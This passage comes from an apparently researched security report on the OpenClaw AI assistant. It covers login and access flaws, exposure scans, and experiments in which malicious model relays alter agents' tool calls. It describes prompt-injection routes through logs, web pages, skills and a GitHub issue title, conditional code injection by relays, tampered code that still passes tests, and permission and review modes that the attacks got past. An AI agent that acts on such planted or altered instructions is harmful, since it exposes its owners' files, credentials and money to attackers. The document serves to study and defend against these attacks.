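The developers repaired all three. The tool now accepts only local addresses and any remote gateway that the owner has configured, and an operator can no longer change the approval list by that route. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as needing no login. That is true of its first step, a tool call, but an outsider would have to get the model to make that call, for example through planted text. Someone who could only write an email might therefore have ended up with the same access as someone who had stolen the owner's login.

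### Names and text that strangers can supply

Outsiders can also reach the assistant through the chat services. For some services, OpenClaw matched its list of permitted senders against names that senders could choose for themselves. Suwansathit and colleagues count thirteen advisories with this cause.

On Nextcloud Talk, for instance, every user has a permanent identifier and a display name. If the owner had permitted "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the assistant instructions. Telegram usernames carried a similar risk because someone else can claim a username after its user gives it up. The Telegram code had an automated test confirming that OpenClaw accepted usernames, so the developers had intended this behavior. They changed OpenClaw to accept only permanent identifiers on both services, and added a repair command that replaces Telegram usernames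 in existing lists with the matching numeric identifiers.

An impostor of this kind could do anything that a permitted sender could.

Log poisoning gave an outsider less access. When a caller disconnected before logging in, the gateway copied some of the descriptive text the caller had supplied into its logs. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the gateway did not filter this text and accepted almost 14,800 characters of it. The fault would be minor if only people read the logs, but OpenClaw also reads them when an owner asks it to find out why something isn't working. A stranger who could reach the gateway could therefore put text into the model's input without logging in.

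Eye Security tried this on its own installation and could not reliably make the agent follow the planted instructions. The agent read the text but warned of a possible prompt injection and took no action. Eye Security argued that a more determined attacker might write something more convincing, given how much space there was. That is possible, but its test gives no evidence for it. The low severity score of 3.1 in GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) seems fair. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, which The Hacker News dates to 14 February.

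Planted text had worked in another test, a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer that MITRE summarises. A web page imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The model then used a command tool to run a script that added lasting instructions to the assistant's future system prompts. Eye Security's test used different text, which the agent found in a different place, so its failure does not show that OpenClaw's agents resist planted text in general.

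Another case involved messages that one OpenClaw agent can send to another agent's conversation. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them. An attacker who had influenced one agent could therefore make it send instructions that a second agent would take for the owner's. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the developers now record where each message came from and add a short note to the model's input marking the message as coming from another conversation. Like any other label in the input, the note does not force the model to treat the message differently.

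A malicious skill does not require a flaw in the login, because the owner installs it. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, that claimed to provide financial data but had no such function. Its instructions led the assistant to tell the owner that a further program was necessary, which was malware. The model produced this reply and nobody altered it on its way to the owner, but the attacker had written the advice. OpenClaw's checks on commands did not help, because the owner ran the program personally.

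### Colleagues who share an assistant

Someone who already has limited access to an assistant may be able to get more access than the owner intended. OpenClaw has tools that let an agent list conversations, read their history and send messages to them. OSV's *CVE-2026-27004* (2026) reports that before version 2026.2.15, these tools gave broader access on shared assistants than some operators intended. The advisory treats this mainly as a configuration issue, which fits the developers' view that people who share a gateway should already trust one another.

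They have kept to that view while adding features for teams. OpenClaw 2.0 introduced shared cloud sessions, where a conversation's owner or an administrator decides whether someone else may read it, suggest changes, work in a draft or take part directly. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* stresses that sharing is not a security boundary, although these controls resemble permissions. An earlier OpenClaw documentation page on multi-user mode calls conversation ownership and visibility "usability features, not security boundaries".

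According to OpenClaw's documentation, when a conversation changes owner, the new owner's personal instructions can go to the model with each later request, including requests from other participants, although the new owner does not gain access to anything or take over anyone's identity. One colleague's standing preferences can therefore shape the answer another receives. OpenClaw intends this, and it may be convenient for a team whose members trust each other, but a dishonest member could use it to influence other people's answers without exploiting any flaw.

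Version 2.0 also addresses what O'Reilly found. Setup now stops before making any changes if a network installation would leave OpenClaw exposed without authentication.

### Routes, attempts and break-ins

A good vulnerability report can establish that a route to the interface existed. Anyone can compare OpenClaw's code before and after the reverse-proxy repair, and Oasis carried out its full attack. Such reports also list the affected versions, so owners can check whether they were ever at risk.

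The vulnerability reports cannot establish that an attacker used the route, and some of these flaws would have made an attack hard for the owner to detect. The gateway did not log wrong guesses from local connections, so an owner who checked the logs after a ClawJacked attack would not have found the thousands of failed attempts before the login. An attacker with a stolen token logs in with the owner's own credential. A lack of reported victims is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

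Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories on OpenClaw, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounts for 121 of them, more than any other part, and also for the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. This supports the view that an intruder could do the most damage at the gateway. But the number of reports doesn't measure attacks, and it also depends on where researchers looked. The first 73 advisories came from a single coordinated audit, and the last 247 came after more researchers joined in and the project improved its handling of reports.

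Only two of the 470 reports concern the connection to the model provider. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute such low numbers to the novelty of this kind of attack and warn that they don't mean there is no risk. Reports may also be few because a dishonest relay can change replies while OpenClaw works exactly as designed, so there may be no bug in OpenClaw to report.

Evidence that outsiders tried to get in comes from a decoy that Fogel and Cohen set up to imitate an OpenClaw gateway. It soon received requests for its configuration and stored conversations, made with the gateway's real commands, so the senders evidently knew the software. Some of them also asked to connect with an older version of its protocol, which Fogel and Cohen took as a sign that attackers were finding gateways without the January repairs. The decoy cannot show that, because it records only what people try on it, not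 what happens on other machines. Some of the requests to run commands would have failed on any OpenClaw gateway, since they called a function it does not have.

There is evidence of a successful attack on at least one other assistant, Cline, an AI coding tool whose developers used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger the sorting by filing a report, and the developers had not guarded against instructions in the report's title. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction for the model to install a package. According to Krebs on Security, which drew on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, the attacker then used several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access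 on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

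## Exposure and tampering measured on the internet

A flaw in a gateway's login does the most damage when strangers can connect to the gateway, and in early 2026 several security companies tried to count the OpenClaw gateways exposed in this way. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, published its count on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company found 40,214 exposed instances (running copies) on 28,663 internet addresses, and that 12,812 of the instances were open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run their own programs on the host computer.

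These scans measure exposure. The evidence of tampering comes from researchers who sent traffic through relays and checked what came back.

### How a scan recognises OpenClaw

A scanner sends an ordinary web request to a very large number of addresses, stores the responses and searches them for features that identify OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* lists several, including the title of the control page, the names on its security certificate and the small icon shown in the browser tab. Scanners can recognize the icon by its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that stays the same if the file is unchanged. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unofficial check of the report against OpenClaw's code, confirmed two of the three features it examined and traced the third to the Moltbot period.

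Such a scan doesn't try to log in, so it counts a control page as exposed whether the page demands a strong password or lets everybody in. The security company Penligent distinguishes gateways that respond, control pages without strong access controls, and versions with a known flaw. SecurityScorecard's total covers all the gateways that respond. Its phrase "exposed OpenClaw control panels with full system access" refers to the assistant's access, and a stranger would still have to get past any login. O'Reilly's manual check in January is more direct evidence of missing logins. He found eight instances with no authentication at all, but he did not examine a random sample.

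The figure for remote code execution is an inference too. SecurityScorecard writes that the instances "appear vulnerable" and does not describe testing any of them. It lists three flaws, all fixed on 29 January:

- The first is the malicious link that stole the owner's token, which required the owner to click.
- The second is in the Mac app and depends on a specially written project path.
- The third lets a command escape from a sandbox, so the attacker must already be able to run one.

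None of these would let a stranger take over a gateway just by connecting to it. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* was therefore wrong, at least about the first flaw, to report that attackers could take over these machines without any action by the user.

### Why the counts differ

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* covered the first days of growth, and Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* covered the two weeks around the project's renaming to OpenClaw. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted only instances that the company considered vulnerable to the link flaw.

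Two later figures came from searches that people outside Censys ran on its search engine. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network security company, ran one live during an interview at a security conference, according to Claw Times. CyberDesserts, a small security blog, ran the other on 31 March and published it in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The largest figure is undated and appears in a list of headlines, Feedbagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*.

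| Period in 2026 | Count | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of January | About 1,000, rising to over 21,000 | Censys | Instances |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Bitsight | Instances seen during the period |
| 3 February | Over 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Instances classed as open to the link flaw |
| 9 February | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's first figures |
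| Soon afterwards | About 42,900 | SecurityScorecard | Addresses |
| Later in February | 135,000 | CyberDesserts | SecurityScorecard's peak figure |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Claw Times | Maor's live search on Censys |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Instances that Censys had scanned since 30 March |
| No date | 605,904 | Feedbagel | Publicly accessible instances |

Some of the differences between counts come from what is counted, since one computer can run several instances and one instance can answer at several addresses. The search method also affects the count. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by page title and 40,214 by icon, within a day of research. Some of that increase was probably real growth, because OpenClaw was spreading quickly, but SecurityScorecard does not separate growth from the effect of the search method. CyberDesserts adds that searching for a program's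 name in its greeting text can return a tiny fraction of what broader fingerprinting finds.

The counts from the two Censys searches in late March differ by a factor of almost eight, and a few days of growth or decline can hardly explain the gap. CyberDesserts published its query, which covered four network ports and only hosts that Censys had scanned in the previous day or so. The account of Maor's search doesn't include the query. If his search was not limited to recent scans, it could have counted gateways that had already gone offline. The smaller figure, 63,070, is better documented and is the safer estimate of how many gateways were reachable at the end of March.

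*ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of AI agents with OpenClaw as its case study, repeats the figure of more than 500,000 and adds that over 15,000 instances were directly exploitable. The second figure is close to the 15,200 that SecurityScorecard reported in February, so it may not describe March.

It is also unclear whether exposure fell after February. CyberDesserts calculates a 53% drop by comparing SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with its own Censys result, and attributes it to patches, firewalls and safer settings. Owners may well have made those changes, but the two figures come from different scanning systems. In the same month Maor reported that the number had almost doubled in a week. The growth in late January is better supported because Censys measured it throughout.

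CyberDesserts found about half of the exposed gateways on the Chinese cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. SecurityScorecard also found many gateways concentrated there and suggests that people were reusing insecure installation templates. Its detailed breakdown by hosting company is unreliable, though, because the percentages add up to about 156%.

These scans miss gateways that accept only local connections, which were also vulnerable to the malicious link and ClawJacked. An owner who closes the port disappears from the count but may still be running an old version. The monitoring company GreyNoise, which CyberDesserts consulted, recorded 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not every probe was aimed at an assistant.

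### The missing denominator for "63% vulnerable"

News reports also quoted SecurityScorecard as saying that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) put the figure next to the 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, and TechRadar treated it as the share open to such attacks. The published numbers do not support TechRadar's reading, because 12,812 is 32% of the 40,214 instances and equal to 45% of the number of addresses (28,663). It would be 63% of about 20,300, but SecurityScorecard published no such total.

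The percentage may have covered a broader group. Infosecurity Magazine reports it as the share that was "vulnerable" in general and mentions remote code execution separately. But the article gives only 1,493 instances associated with known vulnerabilities, far too few to make up the difference.

The page titles give the closest match. SecurityScorecard counted 9,280 control pages titled Clawdbot and 9,048 titled Moltbot, names that predate the fixes of 29 January. Together these 18,328 pages equal 64% of the 28,663 addresses. Someone may have divided a slightly earlier count of old versions by the number of addresses, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. SecurityScorecard does not describe this calculation.

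SecurityScorecard has since revised the report and removed the 63% figure. The current version lists 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses, and its share of 35.4% matches the first number divided by the second. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* also gives 35.4%. Around a third is therefore the best available figure for February, but it is the share of gateways that appeared vulnerable, and nobody tested them.

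The figures on earlier breaches do not show that anyone had broken into an assistant. The first reports mentioned 549 exposed instances that correlated with "prior breach activity", and SiliconANGLE took this to mean that attackers had already compromised some of the environments. The revised report raises the number to 53,300, which is more than all the addresses it counted, and explains that a match means the hosting organisation has appeared in earlier breach records. A large cloud company could match because of an incident unrelated to OpenClaw.

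### Whether the gateway listened to every network by default

SecurityScorecard blamed much of the exposure on a default setting. It wrote that a newly installed OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces, including the public internet. Oasis Security, however, had described a gateway that by default accepts connections only from the owner's computer.

Whether the gateway accepts outside connections by default depends on the installation. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, it accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer. In a container it listens on every interface, because connections from outside the container would otherwise fail. For the assistant to be exposed to the internet, the owner also has to open a port from the container to the outside, or run the container on a network where others can reach it. If the gateway accepts anything other than local connections,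 it does not start until the owner has set up authentication.

That page describes the current version, whereas the scanners found versions from January and February. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* examined version 2026.2.6-3, which was current when SecurityScorecard published, and found nearly the same arrangement. A direct installation listened only on the local machine, but the settings file supplied for Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, opened the gateway to the network. Oasis Security was therefore right about direct installations, and SecurityScorecard presented the container default as a general rule.

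The analysis is a rather eager defense of OpenClaw, with a running count of outside claims that failed against the current code. However, according to the analysis itself, 78% of the control pages in the scan carried names from before the late-January changes, and SecurityScorecard's description may fit those older versions better.

Having the gateway listen only locally by default also gives less protection than it appears to. An owner who runs the assistant on a rented server has to reach it from somewhere else, and may open the gateway to the network or put a reverse proxy in front of it. O'Reilly's report showed that outside visitors can reach a gateway that listens only locally through such a proxy. *ASTELD* lists container mistakes, cloud installations and deliberate choice as the usual reasons for exposure.

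Docker, the most common container software, can also leave a port exposed without the owner realizing it. OpenClaw warns that the computer's ordinary rules for incoming traffic are not the only ones that apply to a port opened through Docker, so strangers may still be able to connect after the owner has used those rules to block it.

### Relays that changed tool calls

The best evidence that people outside laboratories alter an agent's replies comes from tests of relays. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities.

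*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers tested each relay. They opened an account and connected a sandboxed coding agent, which worked on realistic tasks that required it to run commands, install packages and edit files. They let the agent carry out every tool call the relay returned, while the sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and unusual processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious cases and sorted them into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

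The researchers also planted bait in the traffic. It included their own Amazon cloud login credentials, which had no ordinary use, and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A relay could copy these without changing any replies.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
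| Led to use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays in the second row are among the eight in the first. One behaved normally for 50 requests before it began to inject code. The other injected code only when the agent appeared to be running without approval prompts and the project was written in Rust or Go. An owner who tested either relay with a few questions would have found nothing wrong.

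Liu and colleagues counted a relay as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package under an attacker's control. A relay that deleted a warning or changed a figure in an answer would not have counted. Some relays may also have tampered only under conditions that the tests never triggered. The nine relays counted are therefore a minimum for those tested.

These counts (nine out of 428, or 2.1%) are not a reliable estimate for relays in general. The sample came mainly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free relays were built from two open-source templates. The study also did not cover relays that companies run for their own staff or offer by invitation. The comparison between paid and free relays is even less reliable. The rates were 3.6% for paid relays (one in 28) and 2% for free ones (eight in 400), but one case in 28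 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. That case does show that paid relays can alter replies too.

Relays often buy access from other relays, so the operator of a relay may not be the person who tampers with its traffic. In Liu and colleagues' example, a developer pays a reseller on Taobao, who uses a larger reseller, which sends the traffic through the commercial service OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the first reseller, but all of them can read and change the messages. A test from the outside shows that a reply changed somewhere along the route, but not always where.

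### Decoys that received other people's sessions

An honest relay can also expose its users if it depends on a stolen account or has weak security. Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies of this problem.

In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators meet. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Crosley, the researchers could not always tell whether a relay operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had used the key.

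The second study used badly secured relays as decoys, on 20 domains and at 20 internet addresses. These attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Relay operators then began to use the decoys as part of their own service, so the decoys received traffic from people who had never heard of them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and received 99 different credentials. They also received 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers.

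In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was already running without approval prompts, so it would have run a command that a dishonest operator had changed. In the other 39, a permission prompt might still have stopped the command. The researchers changed nothing and kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, so the study shows how many sessions an attacker in their position could have altered, not that anyone altered them.

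The 91% figure should not be generalized to all coding agents, because people whose traffic goes through a chain of cheap resellers may be less cautious than other users. Codex users also differ from the owners of personal assistants, although OpenClaw's default single-operator setup runs commands without approval prompts too.

Security Arsenal describes a smaller decoy with a similar result. A researcher put what looked like an unprotected model service on the internet. Others found it, gave it the names of popular models and added it to lists of free services for developers. Eventually a real coding agent sent it a session, including the conversation so far, a list of the user's files and a list of the tools the agent could use. Nobody had to break into the user's computer, because the agent had been set up to use the decoy as its model and sent the data itself.

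### The Cline and LiteLLM compromises

The attack on the coding tool Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers through an official update. The break-in is confirmed, but it is poor evidence that attackers alter replies, because the victims had not asked for the assistant and were not reading its answers. The installations may not have appeared in the scans, since a direct installation normally accepts only local connections.

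The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is closer to the problem of altered replies. LiteLLM is an open-source relay that teams run themselves to use many models through one service, and the attackers got malicious code into releases of it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. It could therefore have changed tool calls as well as copying credentials. Running LiteLLM to avoid commercial relays would not have protected a team here. Neither Help Net Security nor Crosley mentions a reply that the attackers changed.

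The accounts disagree about how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one with the same name. Crosley cites other reporting that attackers used a stolen token for publishing on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which they got through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. If the token was stolen, the malicious release would have come from LiteLLM's real account, so an owner who checked the package's name would still have installed it.

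LiteLLM has also had ordinary software flaws, including one that let any logged-in user redirect a request so that the relay sent its provider credentials to that user. Its maintainers released fixes in August.

### Altered displays in practice

None of these scans, decoy studies and incident reports documents an attacker changing what an assistant's owner read. The nearest confirmed cases are Liu and colleagues' nine relays, which altered tool calls in the researchers' own test sessions. TechIntelPro's *Intruder Exposes Widespread Security Risks in Moltbot AI Assistants* reports that the security company Intruder observed real attacks on Moltbot involving stolen credentials and unauthorised automated actions, but it does not mention altered replies.

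Altered replies may be rare, because a thief who can copy a mail token has little need to edit conversations. They may also go unrecorded, because an owner who received a convincing false answer would have no reason to report it, and a scan from outside cannot detect one.

Attackers have altered displays in other systems. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analysed a version that interfered with the valves on the centrifuges. This version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms during the attack.

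Faking a plant's readings, as Stuxnet did, was easier than faking an assistant's replies. A plant in steady operation produces much the same readings from one minute to the next, so an old recording was convincing. An assistant's owner can ask anything, in any words, so an attacker would have to write a new false reply each time.

Banking malware is a closer comparison because it deceived ordinary people about their own accounts. In 2009 the security company Finjan described URLZone, a program that infected the computers of German banks' customers. It transferred money while the customer was logged in, then changed the bank's page inside the browser so that the balance looked right and the transfer did not appear. The bank's records remained correct, so a customer who logged in from an uninfected computer or read a paper statement would have seen the missing money.

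URLZone only had to change a few numbers in predictable places on a page, which is easier than editing an assistant's answers. But the bank's customer at least saw a list of transactions, while an assistant's owner may see only a sentence such as "nothing unusual this week".

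## Experiments that alter the assistant's replies

Two groups of researchers have built their own relays, altered the replies passing through them and recorded what the agents did next. Luo and colleagues published their experiments in May 2026, and Fu and colleagues published theirs in July. Both groups had the model's original replies, which an assistant's owner does not have, so they could tell exactly when an agent did something the model's reply had not called for.

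### Code that passes its tests

In the simplest attack that Luo and colleagues describe, the relay changes one part of the reply that the agent software will execute. With a coding agent, that part may contain the program the agent is about to save. Developers usually test such a program, so the researchers checked whether the tests would reveal the change.

Tests often pass even though the altered code no longer does something it should. Luo and colleagues call this "False-Green Verification", after the green that testing tools commonly use to show a pass.

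Suppose a library asks a coding agent for a function that decides whether a card can be used to borrow books. The model writes one that checks whether the card number is in the register and whether the card has expired. The relay deletes the second check before the agent saves the file. The library's developers have two tests, one with a valid card and one with an invented number, and the altered function passes both.

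| Card | Correct answer | Answer from the altered function | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Lend | Lend | Passes |
| Invented number | Refuse | Refuse | Passes |
| Expired | Refuse | Lend | None written |

Both tests pass, so the developers have no obvious reason to look further. A test with an expired card would have exposed the problem, but it would not have shown that anyone had tampered with the reply, because the model could have omitted the expiry date on its own.

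Luo and colleagues tried this on real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, and on APPS, a collection of programming problems. In 69.0% of the Django bug fixes, the altered code defeated a hidden security check while still passing the public tests. On APPS, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests carried the weakened behaviour, with no warning visible to the developer.

The APPS figure is less dramatic than it looks because it counts only solutions that had already passed the tests, and a change that affects nothing the tests examine will nearly always pass them too. The figure shows that passing the tests is almost no evidence of whether someone has altered the code, but it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds overall. The Django figure is more useful because it comes from a real project with tests that its developers rely on.

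Neither figure measures whether a person would notice the change. A developer who read the library function before accepting it might well ask what had happened to the expiry date.

### Agents with other tools

Luo and colleagues also tested agents on tasks other than programming. One test used 160 tasks from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a standard set of tasks for measuring attacks on agents. The table gives the share of tasks in which each attack succeeded. The first column of results is for the attack in which the relay altered the model's reply. The other two are for prompt injection, with the attacker's instructions placed either in the user's request or in a tool's results.

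| Model | Altered reply | Injection in the request | Injection in tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 20.6% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 99.4% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.4% | 38.8% | 8.1% |
| Average | 89.1% | 42.6% | 28.1% |

The gap between the columns shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the connection to the model. It doesn't mean that an attacker who can only email the owner would do better by switching methods.

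The attack succeeded much less often with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the other models. Luo and colleagues' argument that safety training has no effect on what a relay substitutes later can't by itself explain this difference. A likely reason is that an agent calls its model many times during a task, so the model may refuse at a later step or go in a direction that doesn't suit the attacker. A smaller experiment with Claude on travel tasks supports this explanation. The attack succeeded in 71.4% of cases when the relay could override the model's refusals, and in 55.7% when it couldn't.

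ASB also makes the attack easier by adding the attacker's tool to the agent's list before the test begins. The tool is needed because the benchmark identifies a successful attack by a phrase the tool returns. A real relay can call only the tools the owner has already installed. The 89.1% therefore shows that agents will usually carry out an extra step inserted into their plan, but the harm would depend on the owner's tools.

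AgentDojo, the other benchmark, is closer to a personal assistant. Its agents work with simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and an office workspace, and the attacker has to achieve his goal with the tools already there. Luo and colleagues ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An earlier version of their paper gives the results, averaged over six models:

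| Type of task | Cases | Attack succeeded | Owner's task also completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 105 | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| Banking | 144 | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| Travel | 140 | 76.2% | 24.9% |
| Workspace | 560 | 39.5% | 31.0% |

The paper's overall success rate of 73.5% gives the four types equal weight. Workspace tasks make up more than half of the cases, and the rate is about 58% if every case counts equally. Both rates are far above those of the strongest prompt injection, which reached 17.9% by the paper's method and about 11% with cases counted equally.

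The low workspace figure matters because workspace tasks most resemble what people ask of an assistant with access to their mail and files. Luo and colleagues attribute the low figure to the number of steps these tasks require. An attack has more chances to fail when the task needs several actions in the right order.

The relay also had information that a real attacker wouldn't have, because the benchmark specified which tool call would achieve the attacker's goal. This information accounts for little of the result. When the researchers withheld it, the relay had to work out a plan from the tool descriptions in the traffic, and success on the travel tasks with Claude fell only from 71.4% to 66.2%. Control over the tool call mattered far more, since success fell to 22.1% without it.

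### Changed advice and a copied project

Luo and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on real agent software. In the first, a user asked OpenClaw whether to trade Apple shares. The model recommended buying, and the relay changed this to selling. This is the closest either study comes to changing what an assistant's owner reads. The software did not malfunction, and the harm would come from the owner following the advice.

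In the second demonstration, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a maze game. The relay first made the agent read the project folder and collected the contents. It then delivered the model's original reply unchanged, so the user got a working game. Comparing the delivered reply with the original would not have revealed the theft.

Both demonstrations show that an attack can work from start to finish. They don't provide a success rate, and neither was tried on an unsuspecting owner.

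### Whether 88% of agents accept a relay

According to Luo and colleagues, roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a "bring your own key" arrangement, in which the owner supplies a credential from a model provider. The owner can usually also choose the address where the agent sends its requests, and that address can belong to a relay.

The 88% is the average of scores for three groups of products, according to the earlier version of the paper. The researchers scored each group separately, giving half credit for limited support and extra weight to popular products. Coding agents scored 64.1%, while self-hosted chat platforms and software for building agents each scored 100%. The paper's simple count is 23 out of 25 products, or 92%.

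Either number supports the claim that this setting is common. Both cover well-known products that the researchers selected, so neither is an estimate for all agents. They also measure only what the products allow, and an owner whose product has the setting may still connect directly to the provider, without a relay.

### Four hundred malicious tool calls

Luo and colleagues mostly measured whether attackers reached their goals, while Fu and colleagues looked more closely at whether the agent software would stop a malicious tool call before it ran.

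The researchers first recorded coding agents working on three bug-fixing tasks. They then replayed the recorded replies to the agents, altering one reply at a randomly chosen point. Because everything else in the recording stayed the same, they could attribute a difference in the agents' actions to the altered reply rather than to variation in the model's answers between runs.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with the software packages a project uses. They tried every call on every task, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. Of the 400 calls, 277 ran a command, 74 created a file and 49 edited one.

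There were four levels of alteration, beginning with simple replacement and addition.

| Level | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's tool call alone, without the model's text or actions |
| 2 | The model's whole reply, followed by a tool call that the text didn't mention |
| 3 | The model's reply with the attacker's call added, and new text that accounted for it |
| 4 | A new reply based on the model's answer, with the attacker's call included |

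Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with their most permissive settings. None of the four blocked any malicious calls at any level of alteration, from the crudest to the most elaborate.

That result is not very surprising. These settings are meant to let an agent work without stopping for approval, and software that performs no check will not block anything. Once it has accepted a few malicious calls, the rest of the 1,200 runs per configuration add little evidence. The experiment does show that the agents had no other safeguard that would recognise a reply altered in transit.

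### Stricter modes that also failed

Fu and colleagues also tested stricter settings. Across the four agents, they tried ten of the modes that the products offer, and again none blocked any of the malicious calls.

Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent is supposed to read files without changing them. The model is instructed to follow this restriction, but the agent software doesn't enforce it. Even if the model complies, a relay can add a tool call that changes a file, and the software will carry it out.

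In other modes, a model reviews an action before the agent takes it. The agents sent these review requests through the same relay that had altered the original reply, so the relay also had access to the reviewer's answers. Similarly, a person who controls a gateway can answer the owner's questions about whether anything is wrong. Tests with a reviewer on a separate connection gave better results.

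The result for Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode is harder to interpret. This mode approves file changes automatically but normally asks a person before running most other commands, and commands made up more than two thirds of the malicious calls. Fu and colleagues explain why the planning and review modes failed, but not what happened when this mode would have asked for permission. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence about owners who sit at the computer and answer permission requests.

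The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode because it relies on repeated human approval, and they also left out a mode that depends on a list of actions approved in advance. "None blocked in any tested mode" therefore doesn't mean that a careful person would have approved all 400 calls. In one recorded run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries, when the altered reply made it download and run an unrelated script from elsewhere. A person who had to approve that command would at least have had a chance to question it.

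Another limitation is that the experiments used only three tasks. That is enough to show that a relay can get around a restriction that exists only as an instruction to the model, but not to establish how often tampering disrupts a developer's work, which varies with the project and the step at which the tampering happens.

### How much the owner's own task suffered

An owner is more likely to investigate when the assistant fails to do what they asked. Fu and colleagues measured how much the first level of alteration reduced success on the original task, using Claude Code with four different models. The success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the two DeepSeek models, 7.27 with Kimi-2.7 Code and 7.28 with Qwen3.6-Plus. The agents needed between 0.30 and 2.13 extra turns on average.

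Even the largest drop means roughly one more failure in every 14 runs. A developer who uses a coding agent regularly will have seen it fail for ordinary reasons and would probably try again without suspecting the relay.

Using recordings may have made the fall smaller than it would be in practice. Recorded replies were written before the attack, so they continue with the original task as though nothing had happened. A model answering live might have commented on a command it hadn't issued, or stopped to deal with its effects, and the owner could have noticed either.

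Altered replies disrupted the owner's tasks more in AgentDojo than in the bug-fixing study, which could make the attack easier to notice. When a relay altered the replies there, the agent completed the owner's task in an average of only 47.6% of cases, compared with 74.8% under the prompt injections. Part of the difference between the studies comes from scoring. For travel and workspace tasks, AgentDojo requires the final state to match the expected one exactly, so an extra email sent by the attacker can count as a failure even if the owner got everything they asked for. The bug-fixing tasks use software tests, which don't check for extra emails. An owner who only reads the answer might therefore see fewer failures than AgentDojo records.

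Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the owner's request before it reached the model. The attack succeeded about as often, in 75.9% of cases, but the agent completed the owner's task in only 5.6%. Owners will want to know why their task wasn't done, so changing the reply is much more practical for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed.

### From a relay to the gateway

Both groups placed the attacker at a relay. Someone who controls an assistant's gateway also handles the model's replies before tools act on them, so their most basic finding, that agents carry out altered tool calls, applies there too. OpenClaw's default setup resembles the permissive modes that Fu and colleagues tested.

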